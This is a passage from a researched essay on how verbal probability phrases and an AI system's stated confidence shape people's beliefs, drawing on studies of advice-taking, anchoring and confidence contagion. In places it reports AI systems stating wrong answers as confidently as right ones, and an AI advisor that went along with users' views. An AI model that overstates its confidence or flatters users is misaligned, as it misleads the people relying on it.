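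The spread has a cost even when the average reader is exactly right. If readers take different probabilities p from a phrase and such claims come true at a rate r, the average excess Brier score is

(average p − r)² + variance of p

If the answers follow a bell curve, Mauboussin's range for "likely" corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points, which adds about 0.011 to the score. For "real possibility" the standard deviation is about 18 points, which adds 0.033. That is more than the 0.0225 added in the opening example, where readers were 15 points too confident. These errors go in both directions, so they do little to make a population overconfident on average, but they still leave many individuals with a wrong belief.

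### Context, severity and tact

Readers also combine the phrase with what they already know about the event. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. An AI system that calls both a cold and a rare tumor "possible" therefore conveys a higher probability for the cold, which misleads readers if the system assigned both the same probability.

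People also read an expression as more probable when the consequences are worse, even if the events are equally frequent. One explanation is that listeners allow for tact. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which people had to tell a friend that his stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare his feelings were more likely to call it "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him were more likely to say "evenly probable". A patient who knows that doctors soften bad news has reason to read a doctor's "possibly" as a higher probability than the word usually conveys. We can't tell from experiments with human speakers whether she would make the same allowance for a chatbot.

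A phrase can also affect people's decisions in ways that the probability they assign to it doesn't explain. "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that an event will happen, while "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. In another experiment that Dhami and Mandel review, people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when its chance of working was described with a positive phrase, even though they assigned that phrase a lower probability than the negative one.

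### Where AI systems and people differ

Two teams compared the human readings with those of AI systems in 2026, but they measured different things. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what number each of 11 expressions stands for. Each model answered ten times per expression, on a scale from 0 (the event will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will). The researchers compared the answers with the averages published by Mosteller and Youtz.

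The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. That gap would shrink to about 9 points with the 42% human average that Ulmer and colleagues cite, and to about 5 with the 46% in the table above.

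The differences for the other words are modest. People's readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' to almost 96%, so the models' readings average about 5 points higher per word. They average about 4 points higher for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 points higher for "very likely" and "very unlikely". In each pair, the models' readings come closer than people's to adding up to 100%, as they would if the two words were exact opposites.

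Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models inflate negative words more than positive ones. The extra inflation averaged 2.1 points, at the edge of statistical significance, and was less than a point in half the models. It was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The researchers call the difference suggestive, but even if real, it would be too small to matter much.

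Some small models use the words too inconsistently for them to have a stable meaning. In a second test, the researchers gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that fitted it, and then asked the model in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4 nano the average error was 26.8 points, which is larger than the 25 points it would have been off by if it had ignored the phrase and always answered 50.

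Duan and colleagues instead worked out what a model's words are worth from its record. They had models answer questions in sentences that included expressions of uncertainty, and noted which expressions appeared and whether the answer was right. They then looked for the value c of each expression that best predicted the results. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best values are those that minimize the average of

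−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

If an expression always appeared alone, its value would be the share of right answers among those containing it. When an answer contained several expressions, the researchers averaged their values. They also pulled the values of similarly worded expressions toward each other so that rare expressions would not get extreme values.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when it said "sure", almost the same as the 83% people take the word to mean. It was right less often than people would expect when it said "almost certain" (68%, against 92%), "very likely" (36%, against 85%) and "likely" (0%, against 66%). It was right slightly more often than they would expect when it said "I think" (71%, against 63%).

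These values are too unstable to be used as a general conversion from words to probabilities. "Likely" corresponded to 99.7% when the older GPT-3.5 answered medical exam questions. In the GPT-4o results, eight expressions share exactly the same value, among them "very likely", "can" and "because", which suggests that there were too few data to distinguish them. A more robust result comes from giving the models' words the probabilities people usually assign to them. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the models then tended to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where wrong answers tended to sound more confident than right ones (AUROC 0.41).

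A word's record also can't show whether the model made a bad estimate or chose the wrong word for a good one. Petridis and colleagues can separate meaning from accuracy because they ask about the word alone, but giving a word a number is a different task from choosing a word in an answer. A model may give sensible numbers because its training text contains surveys like the ones above, and still write "likely" by default when it answers a question. Eikema and colleagues found almost no relation between ordinary wording and consistency in the models they tested, which suggests that this happens often. The number can also depend on the claim the word is attached to. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave higher numbers for someone else's "likely" when the models themselves treated the statement as true, an effect much larger than in people.

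### When the meanings don't match

If a model does choose its words by its own scale, a perfectly calibrated estimate can still mislead. Suppose it uses "unlikely" for 25% and readers take the word to mean 17%, while it uses "likely" for 75% and readers take that to mean 70%. These invented gaps of 8 and 5 points are somewhat larger than the average gaps Petridis and colleagues measured. Readers would then underestimate both probabilities, so the model's denials would sound too strong and its affirmations too weak.

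The mismatch is separate from overconfidence, and the two can add up or offset each other:

| The model writes | Claims that come true | The model means | Readers hear | Readers' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", well calibrated | 25% | 25% | 17% | Overstated by 8 points |
| "Unlikely", overconfident | 33% | 25% | 17% | Overstated by 16 points |
| "Likely", well calibrated | 75% | 75% | 70% | Understated by 5 points |
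| "Likely", overconfident | 65% | 75% | 70% | Overstated by 5 points |

In the second row, the mismatch doubles the model's 8-point error and raises the excess Brier score from 0.0064 to 0.0256. In the last row, it halves a 10-point error and lowers the excess from 0.01 to 0.0025. Someone who measured only the model's calibration would wrongly rank the second row as the better case.

A mismatch of this kind lowers every probability that readers infer, so it makes them more doubtful of whatever the model is discussing rather than more confident. The effect depends on the claim. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" would feel safer than the model's estimate warrants, and one who reads that recovery is "unlikely" would be too pessimistic. For most words, though, a shift of about 5 points is small compared with the disagreement among readers.

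### What readers go by when there is no probability word

These findings concern answers that contain a probability word, but most AI answers contain none. As the previous section showed, models usually state wrong answers as plainly as right ones, so readers have to judge an answer by its content and style.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge the accuracy of an AI system's answers from its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam items, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. On the whole, people overestimated the systems' accuracy.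 They also could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose them so that the models' confidence would range from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected an AI system to be right 80% of the time might have been correct about its everyday performance and still have looked overconfident here. The models are also several generations old. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since that doesn't depend on knowing the questions' average difficulty.

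In a second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other people AI answers that included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For the exam questions that GPT-3.5 answered, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. People trusted answers much less when the wording was less confident, but they also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

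Length thus raises readers' confidence even when it isn't meant to. Fluency probably does too, since psychologists have long known that people find a statement more believable when it is easy to read. A long, fluent explanation from a human writer is some evidence of knowledge, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to write about it at length, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Self-rated expertise made little difference in the GPT-3.5 experiments. Participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an expected calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the rest.

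Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which a "not sure" explanation accompanied a low token probability, a "somewhat sure" one a middling probability and a "sure" one a high probability. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They had learned when to doubt the AI system but didn't know enough to correct its answers, which in everyday use they could have looked up.

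### Numbers and fixed vocabularies

Institutions that advise governments have tried to solve Kent's problem by giving words official meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. A directive for US intelligence agencies, ICD 203, sets "likely" at 55% to 80% and "very likely" at 80% to 95%. The two scales differ, so a 40% chance is "unlikely" under the American directive, where the word means 20% to 45%, but not under the IPCC's rules, where it means less than 33%.

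Most readers don't adopt the official meanings. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people in 24 countries about statements from climate reports. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compares the IPCC's ranges with the ones readers use, which for "likely" run from about 45% to 65%. The public therefore gives some of the panel's findings little better than even odds of being true. Dhami and Mandel report the same pattern for climate science and intelligence analysis generally, with readers interpreting high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Institutions that choose their words carefully therefore end up understating their findings.

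Printing the official range next to the word helps a good deal. Dhami and Mandel report that it raised agreement with the IPCC's meanings from 28% to 54%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American vocabulary on 924 people. Without any guide, 32% of their interpretations matched the official range, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Two less obtrusive aids, a table that readers could open and a note that appeared when they pointed at the word, made little difference, and only about half of the participants used them.

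Another approach is to define the phrases the way readers already interpret them. Ho and colleagues derived a vocabulary from people's own interpretations and found that new readers understood it better than the IPCC's. Eikema and colleagues similarly trained AI models to choose phrases using the average probabilities that Vogel and colleagues reported for them. This approach can correct the average interpretation, but it leaves the variation between readers unchanged.

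Dhami and Mandel conclude that exact numbers work better than words when much depends on the answer. Advisers tend to prefer words, but the people they advise tend to prefer numbers. Numbers are also easier to combine. When two forecasters both call an event "likely", people tend to count the forecasts and become more certain than either forecaster, but when the forecasts are percentages, people tend to average them. Someone who gets the same "likely" from two chatbots could become overconfident this way, especially if both chatbots learned it from the same text. There is little evidence that less numerate people can't use percentages, and they also do worse than others with probability words.

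Numbers can also be hard to interpret. Given a range such as 60% to 80%, some people take the upper end as the correct value, and others base their decision on the lower end alone. Adding a word to an exact number can bring back some of the vagueness. Patients rated the side effects of a cancer treatment as more likely when they read "common" along with the frequency than when they read only the frequency. Context still affects how people interpret a probability when they see both a word and a number.

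The main limitation of using numbers in AI advice is that they pass on the model's own error more faithfully than words do. In the last row of the mismatch table, the model assigns a claim a 75% probability when such claims come true 65% of the time, and readers happen to take "likely" to mean 70%. If the model wrote "75%" and readers believed it, their error would double from 5 points to 10. However, users and researchers can score a percentage against the outcomes without first having to settle what a word means.

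## What confident advice does to a single judgment

A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% has understood the advice, but she doesn't have to accept it. Psychologists measure how far advice moves people with a simple experiment, whose standard form goes back to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final one. Her weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

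weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400 km, is told 600 km and settles on 460 km has moved 60 km of a possible 200 km, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, although hearing her own answer repeated could well make her more confident in it.

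### How far people move

Most people would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. In a 2000 experiment by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and gave the advice a weight of 0.29. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 such results from 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39. The true average may be somewhat lower, since the meta-analysis also found signs that studies with small effects were missing from the literature. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's.

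The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. If a person's own estimates have an error variance of A and the advisor's have one of B, a weight of w gives the final estimate an error variance of

(1 − w)² A + w² B

which is smallest when w = A / (A + B). With equally good estimates, the best weight is 0.5 and it halves the error variance. A weight of 0.39 does almost as well, with 52% of the original variance. Discounting becomes expensive when the advisor is much better. If the advisor's typical error is half the person's own, the best weight is 0.8, which leaves 20% of the original variance, while a weight of 0.39 leaves 41%.

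AI advice can create this situation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI was right about 76% of the time. Even after seeing the AI's answers, participants got only about half the questions right. They could have come much closer to 76% by adopting every answer, provided the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before.

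Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from advisors with better reputations. The average weight was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. When the description was neutral, people also gave advice more weight on uncertain matters such as forecasts than on questions with a definite answer. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference.

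An average weight can hide very different responses to advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalyzed several advice experiments and found that the weights clustered at 0, 1 and somewhere in between. If six people out of ten ignore the advice, two adopt it outright and two move halfway toward it, the average weight is 0.3, though nobody moved 30% of the way. Himmelstein also describes an experiment on distances between European capitals in which people discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

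### Whether AI advice gets more weight

AI advice seems to get about as much weight as advice from a well-regarded person. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which people weighted an algorithm's advice at 0.45, and a 2022 experiment in which general practitioners weighted an AI system's cancer risk estimates at 0.54. Both figures exceed the overall average of 0.39, but the tasks differed, so they don't show that people prefer a machine's advice to the same advice from a person.

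In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) compared the sources more directly by asking 69 people on a university course to forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of applications to a grant program. The advice was a number the researchers had written in advance and attributed to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The researchers also fitted one weight to all the forecasts for each source, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. Those weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The choice of method affected the weights more than the source did, and it moved the city's AI from the lowest weight to the highest. The comparison is also rough because the forecasting tasks differed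 by source.

When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, they gave their own forecasts a fitted weight of only 0.35. Someone who consults a second chatbot may therefore rely mostly on AI, even if she gives neither chatbot more weight than her own judgment.

Advice can also leave a decision unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with a human or an AI advisor about how much to donate. They preferred the AI, but neither advisor changed how much they gave, compared with people who received no advice. The AI tended to go along with participants' views, which may have left little advice to follow. People may also be more willing to accept advice about facts than about how generous to be.

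### What a confident tone adds

An advisor's confidence can affect a person's final judgment both by setting the probability the advisor conveys and by changing how much weight the person gives it. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone reported evidence for a "confidence heuristic", the habit of treating an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge. This habit is reasonable when confident people are right more often than hesitant ones, but it misleads people when an advisor states wrong answers as firmly as right ones, as many AI systems do.

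Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an AI system conveys 90% when the evidence warrants 75%. With a weight of 0.3, she moves to

50 + 0.3 × (90 − 50) = 62%

If the AI had conveyed 75%, she would have moved to 57.5%. The AI's overstatement of 15 percentage points therefore raised her estimate by only 4.5 points. If the confident tone also raises her weight on the advice to 0.5, she ends at 70%, which is 12.5 points higher than with the honest advice. The extra weight accounts for 8 of those points and the inflated number for 4.5.

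Her final 70% is still below the 75% that the evidence warrants. People who discount advice end up too unsure when an advisor is honest, so some overstatement can bring them closer to the right level of confidence. In this example, the overstatement would make her overconfident only if her weight on the advice exceeded 0.625. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that making an AI system appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy.

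The benefit disappears when the claim is less likely to be true or the person needed less persuading. If the advisor gave the same 90% to a claim that deserved 50%, she would end overconfident by 12 points at a weight of 0.3 and 20 points at 0.5. A person who already gave the original claim 75% would end at 79.5% or 82.5%, respectively. AI systems overstate their confidence mainly on questions that are hard for them, where the extra persuasion is most likely to do harm.

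*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence relied on AI advice too little. Overconfident people may therefore be less swayed by an AI's overstatement, but they also miss more of its good advice.

### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Researchers can isolate the effect of misstated confidence by keeping an AI's answers the same and changing only its stated confidence. Li, Yang and Lee (2024) did this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* with 252 people who identified whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for some participants, 70% for others and 80% for the rest.

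Half of the participants received no help in judging the AI's confidence, and about two thirds of those who worked with a misstated version thought that its confidence was appropriate. Their results were as follows:

| AI's average stated confidence | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 |
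| 80% (overstated) | 70% | 7.2 |

Each error reduced participants' accuracy by about 5 points, or 40% to 45% of what they gained from the accurate version. Participants passed up good advice when they saw the understated version. They switched more often with the overstated version but gained less, so the extra switches probably did more harm than good.

Switching rose from 40% at the lowest confidence to 70% at the highest, which is proportionally similar to the jump from 0.3 to 0.5 in the worked example, although choosing a city is an all-or-nothing decision. The other half of the participants learned which kind of AI they had and saw the correct answers during training. They trusted the AI's answers less when its confidence was too high or too low, so they also gained less accuracy.

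Li and colleagues' AI misstated its confidence by about the same amount on every photo, but its more confident answers were still more likely to be right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested a worse failure, in which the AI expressed high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a participant answered a puzzle, a simulated AI gave its own answer and said it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot test had solved only about 26% unaided.

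On eight puzzles the AI's confidence matched its correctness, so it was either highly confident and right or only slightly confident and wrong. On seven it was either highly confident and wrong or only slightly confident and right, and on the other five it was moderately confident. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and by only 2 points when it didn't.

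People who started with a wrong answer usually accepted the AI's right one when the AI was highly confident, but usually rejected it when the AI was only slightly confident. The researchers measured this with an index on which values above 1 mean that rejection was more common than acceptance. It was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was slightly confident. A similar index compared how often people who started with a right answer switched to the AI's wrong one and how often they kept their own. It rose from 0.14 with low AI confidence to 0.46 with high confidence, so most people kept their right answer even when the AI confidently contradicted them.

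The difficulty of the puzzles helps explain why understatement mattered so much. If about three quarters of participants start with a wrong answer, most participants can gain from good advice, and only about a quarter have a right answer that bad advice could change. On questions that people can usually answer themselves, confident errors could do more of the damage.

Participants also seem to have judged the advice largely by how confident it sounded. On a four-point scale, they rated its usefulness at 2.48 when the AI was highly confident and 1.87 when it was slightly confident. Whether its confidence matched its correctness made much less difference, with ratings of 2.21 and 2.09.

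We should expect a smaller contrast than 20 points versus 2 from real AI systems. An advisor that is highly confident only when right and hesitant only when wrong would have to detect all its mistakes, and the reverse pattern would be just as unusual. Fregosi and colleagues also used different puzzles for matched and mismatched confidence and showed them to everyone in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

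Confidence can fail to persuade, or even backfire, when the advice is unwelcome. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive, at five levels of confidence. They tended to reject confident verdicts of deception even when those verdicts were correct, possibly because people want more evidence than an AI's verdict before they call someone a liar.

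### Feeling surer after advice

Advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In the second experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events such as a camping trip, and researchers randomly chose who would receive an AI-written plan. Those who received one became more confident both in the AI and in their own planning. Because the choice was random, the result doesn't just reflect differences between people who seek advice and people who don't.

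The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly enough and missed key information. The added confidence came with plans that looked more complete than they were.

The AI's displayed certainty has a smaller effect on how sure people feel. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Some of that difference may be justified, since an AI's certainty can signal that a question is easy.

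### Anchoring

People's judgments can also shift toward an irrelevant number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals tossed two dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences moved toward the total. This effect is called anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts toward a number or answer they have already seen.

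Informed advice-taking differs from anchoring because the advice carries information, so moving toward it usually improves an estimate. The formula for weight on advice gives the same result for someone who moves 30% of the way toward a dice throw as for someone who moves 30% of the way toward an expert's estimate. Researchers can separate anchoring from informed advice-taking by varying how informative the advice is. A person who knows the advice is random should give it no weight, so any consistent movement toward it would suggest anchoring. In Bailey and colleagues' data, even advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality got a weight of 0.32, which could reflect some anchoring, but a poor advisor may still know something.

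Both processes can occur at once, but their importance probably depends on whether people form their own estimate before or after seeing the advice. In the standard experiment, people commit to an estimate first, so they have something to compare the advice with. Someone who reads an AI's figure before thinking about the question may start from that figure and adjust too little. Anchoring is then a greater risk, especially if she is in a hurry or has no way to judge the figure.

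Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown limited their time on half of the images. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

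The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It also made participants more confident. But doctors often need to know only whether the percentage is above a threshold, here 25%, and the AI helped less with that. Participants followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, and from the wrong side to the right one in only 29.

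Rosbach and colleagues call the pull toward the AI anchoring and note that it occurred even when following the AI made an estimate worse. That doesn't rule out informed advice-taking, since someone who sensibly trusts a usually helpful advisor will also follow some of its mistakes. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. A pathologist who looks at an image again after two weeks would produce a somewhat different estimate even without AI, and that estimate would tend to agree with a competent AI's because both are based on the same cells. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the weight came from looking again.

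Explanations may lead people to follow an AI's advice more closely. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated sale prices with an AI's help. Showing them how each feature affected the AI's estimate, a common kind of explanation, tended to keep their final estimates closer to the AI's.

### When people have no answer of their own

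The weights above come from people who had to give an estimate before they saw any advice. But people often turn to an AI system because they don't know the answer, and without it they might have suspended judgment, meaning declined to answer because they didn't know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people answer or suspend judgment in five experiments with 3,132 people.

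Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that the model's answers would almost always be wrong. They counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as suspended judgment, and a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

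In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments the researchers showed wrong answers they had recorded from it. In Studies 2, 3 and 4 in the table, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The researchers reminded participants of these payments at every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4 they also displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine might.

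| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

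People almost stopped declining to answer when an AI answer was available, whether or not they had to request it. They also got fewer questions right in total, which means some people who would have answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer after consulting the AI.

Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among people who had no AI and 75.9 among those who could consult it. If we read these ratings as percentages, the average confidence of people without AI nearly matched their accuracy of 28%, while people with AI were overconfident by 66 percentage points. Asking about confidence may have encouraged participants to guess, since fewer declined to answer in Study 2 than in the other experiments.

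Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They requested the AI's advice less often, 4.53 times instead of 5.27 in Study 3, and payment raised the share of correct answers among those with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three studies. Payment had no clear effect on how often people declined in Study 2 but raised the rate by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4. The researchers predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining but found no sign of this.

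At the rates in the table, the average participant in Study 3 who had AI and faced payment would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question. Under these rules it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and in Study 2 the average confidence of people with AI and payment was 73.5. Payment gave them a reason to decline when they had doubts, but the AI's answers had left them with few doubts, so most were right to answer given what they believed.

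Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this deference with the usual finding that people move their answers only about a third of the way toward the advice they receive. The two results are compatible because people give advice more weight when they know little about a question, and someone with no answer of their own has nothing to weigh against the AI's. People may therefore be most likely to accept an AI's errors on the questions they need the most help with.

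The experiments can't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which the AI would be wrong. Participants couldn't have known this, and trusting the AI might have served them well in everyday life. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions, all three models failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether AI advice reduces how often people decline to answer by the same amount when the AI is usually right. In that case, the reduction would often be an improvement.

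Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't vary how confident the AI sounded. Their results show what happens when a plausible answer is available, and the AI's overstatement may have contributed little to them. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same answers in confident and hesitant versions and compare how many people still say "I don't know".

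## Whether people stay more confident after the advice ends

In the film experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult an AI were much more confident than people who couldn't, but most were rating their confidence in an answer the AI had just given them. Their extra confidence may have applied only to that answer. Damage to their own judgment would show only on new questions they answered after losing access to the AI.

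### Confidence alignment between people

People who work together tend to become about equally confident, even if one is better at the task. Psychologists call this confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* cites a 2017 study by Dan Bang and colleagues in which group members' average confidence was more similar when they made perceptual judgments together than alone, regardless of differences in their accuracy. In a 2022 study by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, partners saw each other's answers and confidence but didn't have to reach a joint decision. Their confidence still converged, and the effect could persist when they went back to working alone.

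Matching a partner's way of expressing confidence can be useful. Suppose two equally skilled people always go with whichever of them is more confident. If one says "90%" where the other says "70%" for the same degree of certainty, the first will win most disagreements, including many in which the other is right. They do better if they use the same scale. But someone who adopts her partner's scale may report more confidence without feeling any surer, in which case her own judgment is unharmed.

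In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung separated reported confidence from private confidence in two experiments with 88 people. Participants made quick judgments about dots or colors alongside two computer-generated partners, one overconfident and one underconfident, who were both right 80% of the time. On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the display before settling on an answer. People who feel sure have little reason to look again, so the researchers treated declining to look as a sign of private confidence.

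In one version of the task, participants saw their partner's answers and confidence but never learned who was right. They moved their reported confidence toward their partner's and also changed how often they asked for a second look, so their private confidence had probably changed too. In the other version, participants learned the right answer every time, and the more confident partner's answer counted as the answer for both. They again matched their partner's reported confidence, but they asked for a second look as often as before. Either the feedback or the joint decision could explain the different results, because the two versions differed in both.

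Andreassen, Frith and Yon also found changes in private confidence. According to Birkbeck's news release on their work, *Confidence is contagious, scientists find*, more than 200 people made difficult perceptual judgments, some of them with a partner they believed was human. An algorithm controlled the partner, which always expressed either high or low confidence. Participants became more confident with a confident partner and less confident with an uncertain one, and both effects persisted when they worked alone again. The researchers say they don't know how long such changes last.

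### Overconfidence that lasted for days

Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, tested people again after several days for overplacement, the belief that one ranks higher than one does. Someone who belongs at the 60th percentile but places herself at the 80th overplaces by 20 points. Overplacement is different from poor calibration, since a person can rank herself correctly and still be too sure of each answer.

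Cheng and colleagues point out a problem with a 1993 experiment in which people took a test, saw an overconfident peer's answers and then took the same test again. The participants became more overconfident, but they had also copied many of the peer's answers, so they may simply have trusted the peer. To avoid this problem, Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own performance, mostly on questions that the peer hadn't answered.

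In the first study, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. They then judged more photographs in randomly assigned pairs for 15 minutes and estimated their original performance again. Before the students worked together, partners' overplacement (how much they overestimated their standing) was unrelated (r = −0.12). Afterwards it was moderately correlated (r = 0.32), and students whose partners showed more overplacement had increased their own.

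The other five studies were experiments in which people guessed the weights of strangers in photographs and estimated their own percentile rank. In Study 2, participants first saw two example guesses by a supposed earlier participant, whose true rank was around the 25th percentile. This partner claimed to be near the 90th percentile in one condition and near the 27th in another. The researchers also showed participants the partner's true rank, so anyone could see that the first partner was badly overconfident. Participants who saw no partner ranked themselves almost correctly on average, underplacing by 2 points. The results of the five experiments, in percentile points, were as follows:

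| Experiment | Overplacement after a confident partner | Overplacement after a modest partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: immediately | 15.1 | −10.8 | 26.0 |
| Study 3: through another person | 8.9 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Study 4: during and after contact | 20.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Study 5: immediately | 16.2 | −4.7 | 20.9 |
| Study 5: days later, same task | 14.6 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Study 5: days later, word puzzle | −6.2 | −15.3 | 9.1 |
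| Study 6: partner from own university | 13.9 | −5.7 | 19.5 |
| Study 6: partner from rival university | 2.1 | −1.4 | 3.5 |

In Study 3, new participants saw the real guesses and self-rankings of people from Study 2. The new participants overestimated their own rank more if the person they saw had seen the confident partner, even though they never saw that partner themselves. This indirect effect was about a third as large as the effect of seeing the confident partner directly.

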